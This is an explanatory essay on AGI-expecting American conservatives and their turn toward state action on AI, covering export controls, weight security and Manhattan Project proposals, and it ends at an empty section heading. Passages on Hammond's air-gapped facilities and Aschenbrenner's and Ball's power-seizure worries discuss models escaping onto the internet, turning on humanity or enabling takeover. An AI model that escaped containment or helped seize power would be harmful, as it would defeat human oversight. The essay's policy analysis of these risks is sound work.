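# When expectations of AGI lead deregulatory conservatives to endorse state intervention

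## Who the AGI-aware conservatives are and what they oppose

AGI-aware conservatives are people on the American right who generally oppose regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and who also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years or a couple of decades. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. The label "AGI-aware conservatives" is shorthand for people who hold both beliefs. They have no organization, and some prefer to call themselves classical liberals or techno-optimists.

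The two beliefs are in tension. People who distrust regulators want the government to leave AI companies alone, but people who expect AGI soon tend to think those companies are building something the country must not lose. President Donald Trump expressed versions of both views in the opening of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in June 2026. He credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". In the next paragraph, he wrote that advanced AI raises national security considerations that federal agencies must handle together.

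A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds them. Laissez-faire is the view that government should leave an industry alone except to enforce general law. A laissez-faire conservative can therefore accept a court making a company pay after its product has injured someone. A precautionary rule restricts a technology before anyone has shown harm, on the grounds that serious harm is possible. An example is a law that forbids companies to release a model until they prove that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

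### The case against regulating AI

The ordinary conservative case starts with a presumption in favor of innovation: people may build and sell new things unless someone shows good reason to stop them. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. Dean Ball, a policy writer who led the drafting of Trump's AI strategy in 2025 and now works at OpenAI, made a fuller case in early 2024 in the first post of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that technological progress is the only way people have found to durably improve their material well-being, and that because things decay, progress is also needed just to maintain living standards.

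In the same post, Ball argued that government should be limited mainly to security, the rule of law and property rights. He doubted that officials could make the spread of AI "beneficial", because neither they nor anyone else knows what the word concretely means for a technology with so many uses. He thought society would have to work that out imperfectly and over a long time.

Another concern is regulatory capture, in which established firms turn regulation to their own advantage. Large companies can afford compliance staff and help write the rules, while small competitors and volunteer projects often cannot. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that he first entered the field to defend open-source AI, which anyone may download and run, because he feared a world in which a few companies held most of the power. Regulation might damage open source, but he added that open source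 might turn out to be a terrible idea and that nobody yet knew enough to say.

Ball's argument about timing rests mainly on that uncertainty. Rules create path dependency because a legislature rarely rebuilds agencies and procedures once it has designed them around one picture of a technology. His example was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills on the job. Engineers might achieve it by giving models a vastly larger working memory, which would hardly change the problem for regulators. Or they might find a way for a model to rewrite itself as it learns, which would create quite different risks. A legislator who acts now has to guess which will happen.

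Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that a government that waits until it can see the danger may have no time left to prepare, and that early rules at least give officials practice. Ball answered that imposing a policy on millions of people takes more confidence than placing a personal bet, and that being 60 or 70 percent sure of one's vision of the future is not enough. He also expects AGI to change how government itself works, so he sees little point in extending today's aging agencies to cover it. His expectation of AGI thus becomes a reason to regulate later. Wiblin's objection still applies, though, because a late start is more harmful if AGI arrives soon.

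Ball makes exceptions where the threat is specific. He thinks governments were right to prepare new encryption in advance because quantum computers would break existing codes, and he views defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases similarly. He also doesn't think lawsuits after the fact can deal with every danger, remarking that the right to sue would be of little use against a terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic.

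### The camps on the right

Many conservatives do not share this outlook. In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative in August 2026, Luke Nicastro described three broad camps. One camp, the skeptics, comes mostly from the religious and populist right. They worry about jobs, children, local communities and the power of large technology companies, and they favor constraints such as limits on minors' access to chatbots or on new data centers. Nicastro counted Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among them.

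The techno-optimists want to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible. Many of them believe the US is in a race with China that it could lose if it hesitates at all, and they want federal law to override state AI laws (preemption). This is the smallest camp, but it has money and access to the top of government. Its best-known figures include the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI. A large pro-business middle, including most elected Republicans, falls between the two camps. Its members usually side with the optimists and make small concessions to the skeptics. For example, they will ask data centers to pay extra for electricity but won't support laws that would stop construction.

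Nicastro sorted people by how warmly they welcome AI rather than by how powerful they expect it to become. He called Ball probably the most eloquent spokesman of the optimists, and most AGI-aware conservatives are optimists or close to it. But a skeptic can also expect superintelligence and fear it. Ball told 80,000 Hours that people who fear an AI catastrophe fit in better on the right than on the left, because many progressive critics of technology companies cannot believe that those companies are about to do anything so momentous.

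Chip exports are one of two issues that cut across the camps. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, while AEI and the Hudson Institute, both otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it. In *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, a January article, Mitchell (2026) places opponents of these sales in a separate national security coalition, alongside the accelerationists, the populists and the pro-family groups. Hawley is also in this coalition. He wants to keep American chips from China because he wants to beat China, a reason that doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI. Support for a given intervention is therefore weak evidence that someone expects AGI.

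Nicastro also found supporters and opponents of government equity stakes in AI companies among both the skeptics and the optimists. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a national wealth fund with significant control over the industry. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked his bill in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026). But Trump had also talked of sharing equity, as the host of The Cognitive Revolution noted in a June 2026 podcast episode, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball said in the episode that households might receive equity in the companies, but the government should not.

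### The foundation, Hammond and Ball

Much of these conservatives' thinking comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became the Lincoln Network, and took its present name in 2023. Nicastro attributes its influence partly to its ability to speak to all three camps. Its donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Coefficient Giving, which is a large funder of AI safety work, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has also backed a $100 million political committee against strict AI safeguards. The foundation generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public, so the views below belong to individuals.

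Samuel Hammond is its chief economist and directs its work on AI. He was previously an economist for the Canadian government, a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center and director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another think tank (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he called AGI quite near. He expects institutions to change as much as they did in past technological transitions. He already wanted government oversight of frontier labs in 2024, when he published ninety-five theses on AI. One proposed singling out the AGI labs, as a temporary measure, by the amount of computing power they use. Mowshowitz (2024) enthusiastically endorsed it in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*.

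On November 2, 2026, Hammond announced that the foundation's AI Policy program would become Super Intelligence Policy. Five weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). By October 4, he had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

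The foundation was following a fashion, and Hammond joked about it, comparing the change to the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and offering a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every web page. But in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he also argued that today's frontier models already qualify as super intelligence, which he defined as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon do so in every cognitive domain. His definition is less demanding than the usual one, which requires superiority in nearly every field. He called the prospect of AI that automates its own research an urgent question of "national readiness". He differed from Trump's usage on one point, advising this and later administrations to reserve the term for frontier systems rather than apply it to every algorithm.

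In the December 2025 interview, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He expected general superintelligence, as opposed to systems that excel at a single task, in about five to ten years, or a little longer. He doubted that it would be godlike, because some problems require access to the physical world and replacing machinery takes time. He thought it quite unlikely, though possible, that a model would turn on humanity of its own accord.

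Ball's career matters here because he has changed employers often and those employers have interests. Before he took up AI policy, he worked at several conservative and free-market institutions, including the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution. He served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from mid-April to August 11, 2025 (MeriTalk, *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*), where he led the drafting of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main strategy document on AI. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that he left by choice, mainly because he thought others were better suited to carry out the plan. He then became a senior fellow at the foundation. On June 18, 2026, his colleagues Graves and Bodach (2026) announced in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* that he would start at OpenAI on July 6 and stay on at the foundation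 as a non-resident fellow.

OpenAI buys chips and electricity, submits models to government tests and competes with other labs, so almost any intervention in AI affects its business. Ball's team there reports to the chief strategy officer and works on proposals for legislation, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. He says he keeps an independent voice as a writer, and his posts on the company's site carry a notice that the views are his own. His later remarks, including those he made after agreeing to join, call for more caution than his forecast and his case against early rules, which predate the job. In the June podcast he warned against anti-competitive moves that companies present as safety measures, and he gave Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, as his example. But in the same conversation he defended Anthropic against the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a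 supply-chain risk, and said he would have resigned from government over it.

Some of Ball's former allies already thought he had softened his opposition to regulation. *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, a 2026 essay in Compact, quoted him as opposing almost all AI regulation, then noted that he had co-written a newspaper article in favor of guardrails against catastrophic risk. Accelerationists denounced him as a turncoat. Ball replied that he regards the state as "a kind of tragic necessity".

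### How expecting AGI changes the calculation

Suppose AI is an ordinary product, like accounting software. If foreign spies copy a lab's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, they can run the model themselves and the lab loses sales. The lab bears that loss, so it has good reason to pay for its own security, and the state only needs to enforce the law against theft. If a Chinese company builds a better model honestly, American firms lose business and American customers gain a supplier.

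Suppose instead that AI determines national power, because the country with the best models also has the best cyberweapons and the fastest military research. The lab still loses the same sales, but every other American also loses some security, and no customer pays the lab to prevent that loss.

Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and the country another $100 billion if AI proves decisive. A security program costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The program is worth 0.1 × $2 billion, or $200 million, to the lab, so its directors turn it down. It is worth 0.1 × ($2 billion + *p* × $100 billion) to the country, including the lab, where *p* is the probability that AI is decisive. That exceeds the program's cost if *p* is above 8 percent. Someone who puts *p* at 2 percent can therefore leave security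 to the lab and remain a consistent free-marketeer, while someone who puts it at 80 percent sees a program worth $8.2 billion that no company will buy, which is the usual argument for funding an army through taxes. The same reasoning applies to exports, because a chipmaker collects the price of a sale while the country bears the loss of its lead.

Similarly, Trump's June order made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and to defend government computers (Federal Register, 2026).

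The weak point is *p*. A high chance of superintelligence does not by itself make *p* high, since AI must also turn into power quickly enough for a lead to matter. Ball doubts this will happen so quickly. He recalled that when he was in government, the difficulty was getting the armed forces to use AI at all. People can also want to beat China without having any view on AGI. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) described beating China as the White House's "master rationale" for unconstrained development. Critics on the left reject the premise altogether. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and has helped turn the government into the industry's "chief enabler".

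A high *p* also raises the danger from the state itself. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argued that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and taxpayers, and that automated forces and data-center revenue could free them from it. A conservative who accepts this has reason to fear a government that guards AI too closely as well as one that does not guard it at all. Ball's answer was to keep collective action "as narrow and modest as possible", and he had earlier proposed that private bodies, under government supervision, do much of the overseeing. The interventions in dispute are these:

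- protecting frontier labs' model weights and research secrets from foreign spies;
- restricting exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China;
- building power plants and data centers faster, with federal help over permits, land and money;
- testing the strongest models for dangerous abilities, with government evaluators;
- restricting releases, so that a company must delay or limit access to a finished model.

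## Precedents from Hamilton to Operation Warp Speed

Conservatives who want the state to do any of these things usually look for a time when it did something similar. American Compass's *When "That's How It's Always Been Done" Is a Winning Argument* argues that they do this because they doubt policymakers are wise enough to judge a proposal on its merits alone, and so also ask what tradition it belongs to. American Compass is a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. The usual objection to such support is that the US cannot beat China by becoming more like China. An American precedent helps answer that objection if it resembles the case at hand.

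### Hamilton's report and its modern readers

In January 1790, the House of Representatives asked Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, for a plan to promote manufacturing, especially of military supplies that the country was buying from foreigners. He delivered his *Report on the Subject of Manufactures* in December 1791. Hamilton argued that a new American mill could fail even if it would eventually match a British one, because the British mill already had trained workers, capital and customers, and often a subsidy from its government. Economists later called this the infant-industry argument. It supports only temporary help, and Hamilton doubted the wisdom of subsidizing long-established manufactures.

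Hamilton proposed two main tools, tariffs and bounties. A tariff taxes imports, which lets domestic producers charge more. A bounty is a payment from the Treasury to the producer. Hamilton thought bounties were in some ways better because they encourage production without raising prices, but they cost the government money, while tariffs bring it in. Irwin found in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"* that Congress adopted nearly all of the tariff proposals in 1792 and gave the bounties no support. The tariffs were moderate because Hamilton relied on import duties to pay the public debt and needed imports to keep arriving. The program therefore cost the Treasury very little, and private owners built and ran the mills. The large manufacturing company that Hamilton promoted at Paterson, New Jersey, had stopped production by 1796.

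Vice President JD Vance said in a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Michael Knowles that economic policy on the right is now "much more Alexander Hamilton than it is Milton ...", and that the Hamiltonian tradition is not laissez-faire. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance is wiser than his libertarian friends* defended him against libertarians, one of whom had called him a socialist. But Vance was not talking about AI. The Daily Wire's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision in Interview With Michael Knowles* connects the remark with trade, tariffs, manufacturing and industrial policy.

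The link to AI is clearer in *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians*, an early 2026 essay in The Atlantic by Walter Russell Mead. Mead, a foreign policy scholar at the Hudson Institute, gave this name to the technology executives and investors who had joined Trump's coalition. In his account, they think AI will disrupt American life on a massive scale, and they fear the Chinese government's ability to direct huge resources into the areas it chooses. They still want low taxes and light regulation, which makes the history Mead recalled awkward for them. Hamilton's heirs backed canals, then railroads, then highways, and each technology needed new institutions and laws. Managing the consequences also required the administrative state that many conservatives now deplore.

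The Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy network, has published a case for making the US the "arsenal of AGI". It cites China's state research institutes and a trillion-yuan fund (about $138 billion) that Beijing set up in 2025 with a twenty-year commitment to frontier AI and related fields.

Free-market conservatives also claim Hamilton. Power Line's *Milton Friedman Isn't Running the Show Anymore* (2026), a reply to Vance, describes a Hamilton who expected private business to lead while government supplied sound credit, enforceable contracts, patents and infrastructure. Its author still accepts tariffs that secure goods important to national security. The Freeman's *Alexander Hamilton's Contradictions* concludes that probably neither faction is right about Hamilton, since his policies were less intrusive than those of today's national conservatives. Irwin's account of the tariffs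 as moderate supports that conclusion about his policies.

Hamilton's argument about military supplies is closer to the AI debate than his tariffs are. He thought greater independence and security would make up for any loss of efficiency, as Law & Liberty's *Autarky, from Hamilton to Trump* explains. Conservatives who expect AGI reason the same way when they ask a chipmaker to give up sales to China.

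### The Manhattan Project and Vannevar Bush

In 1942, the US Army took charge of the effort to build an atomic bomb and put General Leslie Groves in command. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. Most of this paid for giant plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and everything they made. It tried to keep the results secret, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

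Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed wartime research, sent President Truman *Science: The Endless Frontier* in July 1945. He argued that government should keep paying for basic research in peacetime, because the benefits of such research arrive too slowly and spread too widely for a private investor to collect. He proposed a national foundation that would spend $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth. Universities would do the research and companies would turn it into products. Bush wanted to help companies mainly indirectly, by training scientists, improving the tax treatment of research and strengthening the patent system. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, with far less money than he had asked for.

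Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took Bush as his model for the White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), which he sent to the president in July. He kept Bush's case for basic research but rejected the division of labor. Kratsios wrote that policymakers had assumed for decades that technological strength would follow if government funded research, protected intellectual property and kept markets open. He called this a "laissez-faire assumption" that "does not survive contact with competitors who have built technological states". His examples were flat-panel displays and advanced batteries, which Americans invented and Asian firms manufactured.

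Kratsios also wanted to remove rules. He praised "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build and test without asking first, and accused regulators of considering the risks of action but not those of inaction. He reconciled the two positions by writing that permissionless innovation "must be married to strategic purpose". This is close to the position of AGI-aware conservatives, although Kratsios based his argument more on rivalry with China and the needs of American science than on any forecast of AGI.

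He named the Manhattan Project and Apollo as forerunners of the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific instruments and data with AI models, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Its 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 people and receive roughly $20 billion a year. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including leading AI companies. The mission applies AI to science, whereas the proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI would have the government help build AGI.

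### CoCom and Apollo

The US and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep weapons and militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan and Australia later joined. The members agreed on lists of goods, and each government enforced them through its own licensing system. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc usually needed the consent of all the others. These controls limited companies' sales but left them their factories, research and other customers.

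CoCom needed almost no budget, so its cost fell on exporters. In 1987, a US National Academies panel estimated that American national security export controls had cost the economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The controls were also only as effective as the least careful member's enforcement. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994. CoCom is the nearest precedent for the current controls on AI chips, though neither Mead nor the Washington Examiner's advocate of a Warp Speed for AI mentions it.

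Apollo is a much more popular comparison. In 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. The program cost about $25 billion, or more than $250 billion in today's dollars. NASA set the schedule and the specifications and was the only customer, while contractors such as Boeing, Grumman and North American Aviation built the rockets and spacecraft. Trump invoked Apollo and the Manhattan Project in the letter that commissioned Kratsios's report, and Kratsios described the landing as a product of national will.

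### SEMATECH and Operation Warp Speed

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for memory chips. Fourteen American chipmakers responded in 1987 by forming SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing, and the Reagan administration agreed to match their money through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The federal share was about $100 million a year until 1996, or more than $800 million in all. The consortium worked on production problems its members shared, such as etching and lithography (printing circuits onto silicon). Each company still designed, made and sold its own chips.

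Kratsios presented SEMATECH as the defining American example of a research consortium and described a successor, EUV LLC. In 1997, this group of chip companies hired three national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography. By 2001, it had a prototype and had filed more than 150 patents. Every leading-edge chip now depends on this technology, but the only company that makes the machines is European. Kratsios therefore had to count EUV LLC both as a success of public-private cooperation and as a case of American research that enriched a foreign company. He recommended new consortia for semiconductors, engineered tissue and nanotechnology, but did not propose one for building frontier models.

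Operation Warp Speed, from Trump's first term, is the most recent precedent. In May 2020, the administration set out to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Companies normally finish their trials before they pay for large-scale production, because most candidate vaccines fail. The government took over that risk. It ordered doses in advance, so companies knew they would have a buyer, and it paid for factories to start producing several vaccines while the trials were still running.

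By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $18 billion. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development as well as an order for doses. Pfizer took no development money but had an order worth $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses. Regulators authorized both vaccines that December. Some of the other vaccines the government backed arrived late or never reached American patients. AstraZeneca's, which had received up to $1.2 billion in government backing, never won authorization in the US. The planners had expected some losses of this kind, because nobody knew in the spring which vaccine would work and each month of delay did so much harm.

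Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, applied this model to AI in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He drew on a forecasting workshop at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered AIR-10, an automated researcher that could compress ten years of AI progress into one. The participants doubted that government could run such a project directly, because private companies have the talent and the lead. Laye concluded that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible.

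He proposed instead that government define AIR-10 and set tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power, protect the work from foreign spies and form partnerships with allies. He was certain that, with the right coordination, this would produce AIR-10 within a year. He gave little argument for this timeline, and his plan included no advance purchases, which were central to Warp Speed.

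### How well the precedents fit AI

A government can run a technology program most easily when it is the only buyer, everyone can tell whether the program has succeeded, and the government controls the knowledge that rivals want. The precedents differ widely on these points.

| Case | Main buyer | Defined goal | Secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's tariffs | Private customers | None | Some, mostly British |
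| Manhattan Project | Government | A working bomb | Yes, held by government |
| Bush's research program | None; government gives grants | None | Little; scientists publish |
| CoCom | Private and government customers | None; denial continues indefinitely | Some, held by companies |
| Apollo | Government | A Moon landing by 1970 | Limited |
| SEMATECH | Private customers | Catching up with Japan | Shared among members |
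| Operation Warp Speed | Government | 300 million vaccine doses | Some, held by companies |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Mostly private customers | No agreed finish line | Yes, held by companies |

Only the Manhattan Project meets all three conditions. Frontier AI shares its secrecy, but companies hold the secrets, and they have their own customers and investors. American companies committed more than $400 billion to AI infrastructure in 2025, which Kratsios noted is more than the Manhattan Project and Apollo together cost after inflation. He cited this to show how large the moment is, but it also weakens the comparison. Washington paid for the bomb and the Moon landing because no company would have. Kratsios wrote that AI research is "flush with capital", and that the government's contribution is to direct it toward important scientific problems.

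Laye's proposal has the same difficulty. An advance order persuades a company to build something it would otherwise consider too risky, but the frontier labs are already building. The goal is also harder to specify. A clinical trial can establish whether a vaccine prevents disease, but researchers could argue at length over whether a model has made AI progress ten times faster. Laye's argument about security is stronger. The workshop found a critical gap in the labs' defenses against spies, and the government has experience in counterespionage that Silicon Valley lacks.

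The older, less glamorous precedents fit better. Like today's chip controls, CoCom regulated what private companies could sell abroad but did not take over their work. SEMATECH could be a model for funding research that every lab needs but none wants to fund alone, perhaps on protecting model weights.

### The free-market reply

Opponents of these programs also cite a precedent. The Patriot Post's *For America to Win the AI Race, Keep Government's Hands Off* (2025) points to the early internet industry, in which AOL, Netscape and MySpace lost to better competitors without officials choosing among them. American companies then dominated the digital economy for three decades. Kratsios cited the internet in support of his side too, describing it as the product of a partnership between government and business. Both are partly right, since the Pentagon paid for the first network and private companies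 later built the commercial industry with little regulation. But the companies in the *Patriot Post* article arrived after the network existed, so their success is weak evidence about whether government should have funded it.

Other critics fear that public money ties the state to particular companies. Mises Wire's *The Hamiltonian AI Curse* compares the AI industry with the speculators who bought state war debts cheaply before Hamilton had the federal government take them over at full value in 1790. Those investors then had a strong incentive to lobby for the government that owed them money. The essay is a polemic, but it also warns that officials will find it hard to let a company fail once they decide it is essential to national security, and that warning does not depend on the essay's view of AI. The AI Now Institute also argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily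 make a nation competitive.

SEMATECH offers the best test of these objections, because its member companies were commercial rivals with their own research budgets. But its part in the American industry's recovery is hard to isolate. Its defenders can point out that American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s. In the same period, a 1986 trade agreement restrained Japanese exporters, South Korean companies took memory business from Japan, and Intel prospered with processors.

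In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin, the historian of Hamilton's tariffs, and the economist Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies. They estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. This could be a benefit, because companies that share results need not repeat each other's experiments. But if the consortium saved its members that much, they had reason to fund it themselves, and the subsidy may have paid for little research that would not have happened anyway. The members continued the consortium without federal money after 1996.

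The charge of favoritism also has some support. Members had to pay at least $1 million a year, which kept out many small companies. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, complained that taxpayers were subsidizing his larger competitors. A consortium of today's frontier labs could draw the same complaint from startups and open-source developers.

The strongest figure Kratsios gave for public investment was an estimate that the $3.8 billion federal investment in the Human Genome Project generated $796 billion in economic activity. But this is a gross figure, which does not subtract what the same scientists and investors would have produced elsewhere. At least some of the sequencing would also have happened without the government, because a private company, Celera Genomics, competed with the project from 1998.

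These objections are strongest against subsidies for work that companies already want to do. They are weaker when a company would bear only a small part of the loss, as when foreign spies steal a model. The argument of Hamilton's critics has a similar limit. Law & Liberty's *Debating Alexander Hamilton's Case for American Manufacturing Greatness* points out that a foreign subsidy can simply mean cheaper goods for Americans. But low prices help little if the supplier cuts off military goods in a war.

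## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2023 to 2025

People have used the name "Manhattan Project" for two different AI proposals. In one, the government builds powerful models to find out whether people can control them. In the other, it helps American companies reach AGI before China does. These aims can conflict, because a finding that nobody could control AGI would fulfill the first but require abandoning the second.

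### Hammond's project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond proposed a safety project in Politico in May 2023 and gave the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He thought time was short. In about two years, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for "weak" AGI, which could match a typical college-educated person at most tasks, from around 2040 to 2026. Ordinary rulemaking, with its consultations between agencies and its comment periods, could not keep up. His project would have five functions:

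- coordination: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols;
- secure computing: the government would build data centers with no link to outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet;
- joint safety research: companies would have to collaborate on it, and to train and test risky models in the secure facilities;
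- outside access: academic scientists could study the inner workings of large models;
- a government cloud: agencies could train their own models without handing over sensitive data, which would also offset corporate power.

Hammond wanted officials to compel the companies to cooperate. He sorted their work into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology labs. Green work, which used or extended existing models, could continue undisturbed, and he thought this covered nearly all commercial products. Orange work covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the frontier. Companies would have to disclose it confidentially, submit to tests and audits, and keep the model weights private. Red work covered the largest training runs, which could take place only in government data centers. Compute could serve as a rough test for the tiers, with the threshold falling as training became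 more efficient.

The government would also pay for models far larger than any company could yet justify. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, less than a hundredth of the cost of the original Manhattan Project. With a few billion dollars, officials could see what the labs would be selling years later. He also wanted money for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to explain the neurons, or individual units, of the older GPT-2, but the explanations accounted for most of the behavior of only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. No company had much reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse. Conservatives who accept public funding for basic research can accept this argument on the same grounds.

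Hammond admitted that such a project might produce an uncontrollable superintelligence. He preferred to find out in a sealed facility, where a bad result might at least give the government solid grounds to shut down the research.

He opposed sweeping license requirements, because criminals would ignore them and threatened industries would use them against competitors. But his red tier was a strict precautionary rule that would have barred every private company from conducting the largest training runs on its own premises, before any such run had hurt anyone. It was narrower than the licensing he opposed and would have left almost all existing AI businesses alone.

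### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page series of essays on the race to AGI. He called himself a big believer in the American private sector and said he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in an industry, though he is not a conservative activist. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI (biography, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), so he stood to profit if his forecast was right.

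Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the algorithms. He estimated that each was growing about 3.2-fold a year. Together they give a tenfold increase each year and a 10,000-fold increase in four years. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The growth rates are measurable, but the date depends on the school comparison, which is loose.

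Next, he expected AGI to automate AI research, with perhaps a hundred million copies of a model working on better algorithms and making a decade's progress in a year. At half an order of magnitude annually, a decade of algorithmic progress is a factor of 100,000. He concluded that superintelligence would follow by about 2030. This step assumes that progress is limited mainly by the number of researchers. If it is limited by the supply of chips for running experiments, extra copies will help much less.

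Third, Aschenbrenner argued that private labs cannot protect such a system from foreign spies. He predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). This led him to the idea of a government-led effort, which he called The Project.

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argued that security alone made a government project necessary. He also wrote that superintelligence would be a weapon and that no chief executive should command it. He thought regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week and someone had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run. In his view, only a government could assemble a coalition of democracies and stop hostile states from building their own systems.

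He did not think this required literal nationalization. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the Senate should confirm the officials in charge. Companies could sell civilian products once the dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built jet airliners after making bombers.

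Aschenbrenner presented a government AGI project mainly as a prediction. He expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028 regardless of whether people wanted it to, but he also argued at length that it should. The prediction requires evidence that officials will come to share his view of AI, while the recommendation requires evidence that a government project would work better than the alternatives. He said he was not confident that the project would be competent.

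Espionage is a weaker reason to merge the labs than he claimed. Intelligence agencies could help labs protect their models without merging them, and wartime secrecy did not keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union. His argument about who should command the technology is stronger. He called it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the conservative thinker who trusted long-lasting institutions. He argued that American courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures failed their first test. But he also warned that a lab's chief could seize power without his employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Ball's warning about automated armies raises the same concern about a president.

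He complained that almost nobody had worked out how to run such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, later tried to do so, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. She proposed a board of technical experts empowered by Congress to block the training of a new model, a right for staff as well as leaders to call an emergency pause, and a protected channel for dissent. She also wanted the project to remain able to abandon the race if the evidence showed that it could not build AGI safely.

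### The commission's recommendation

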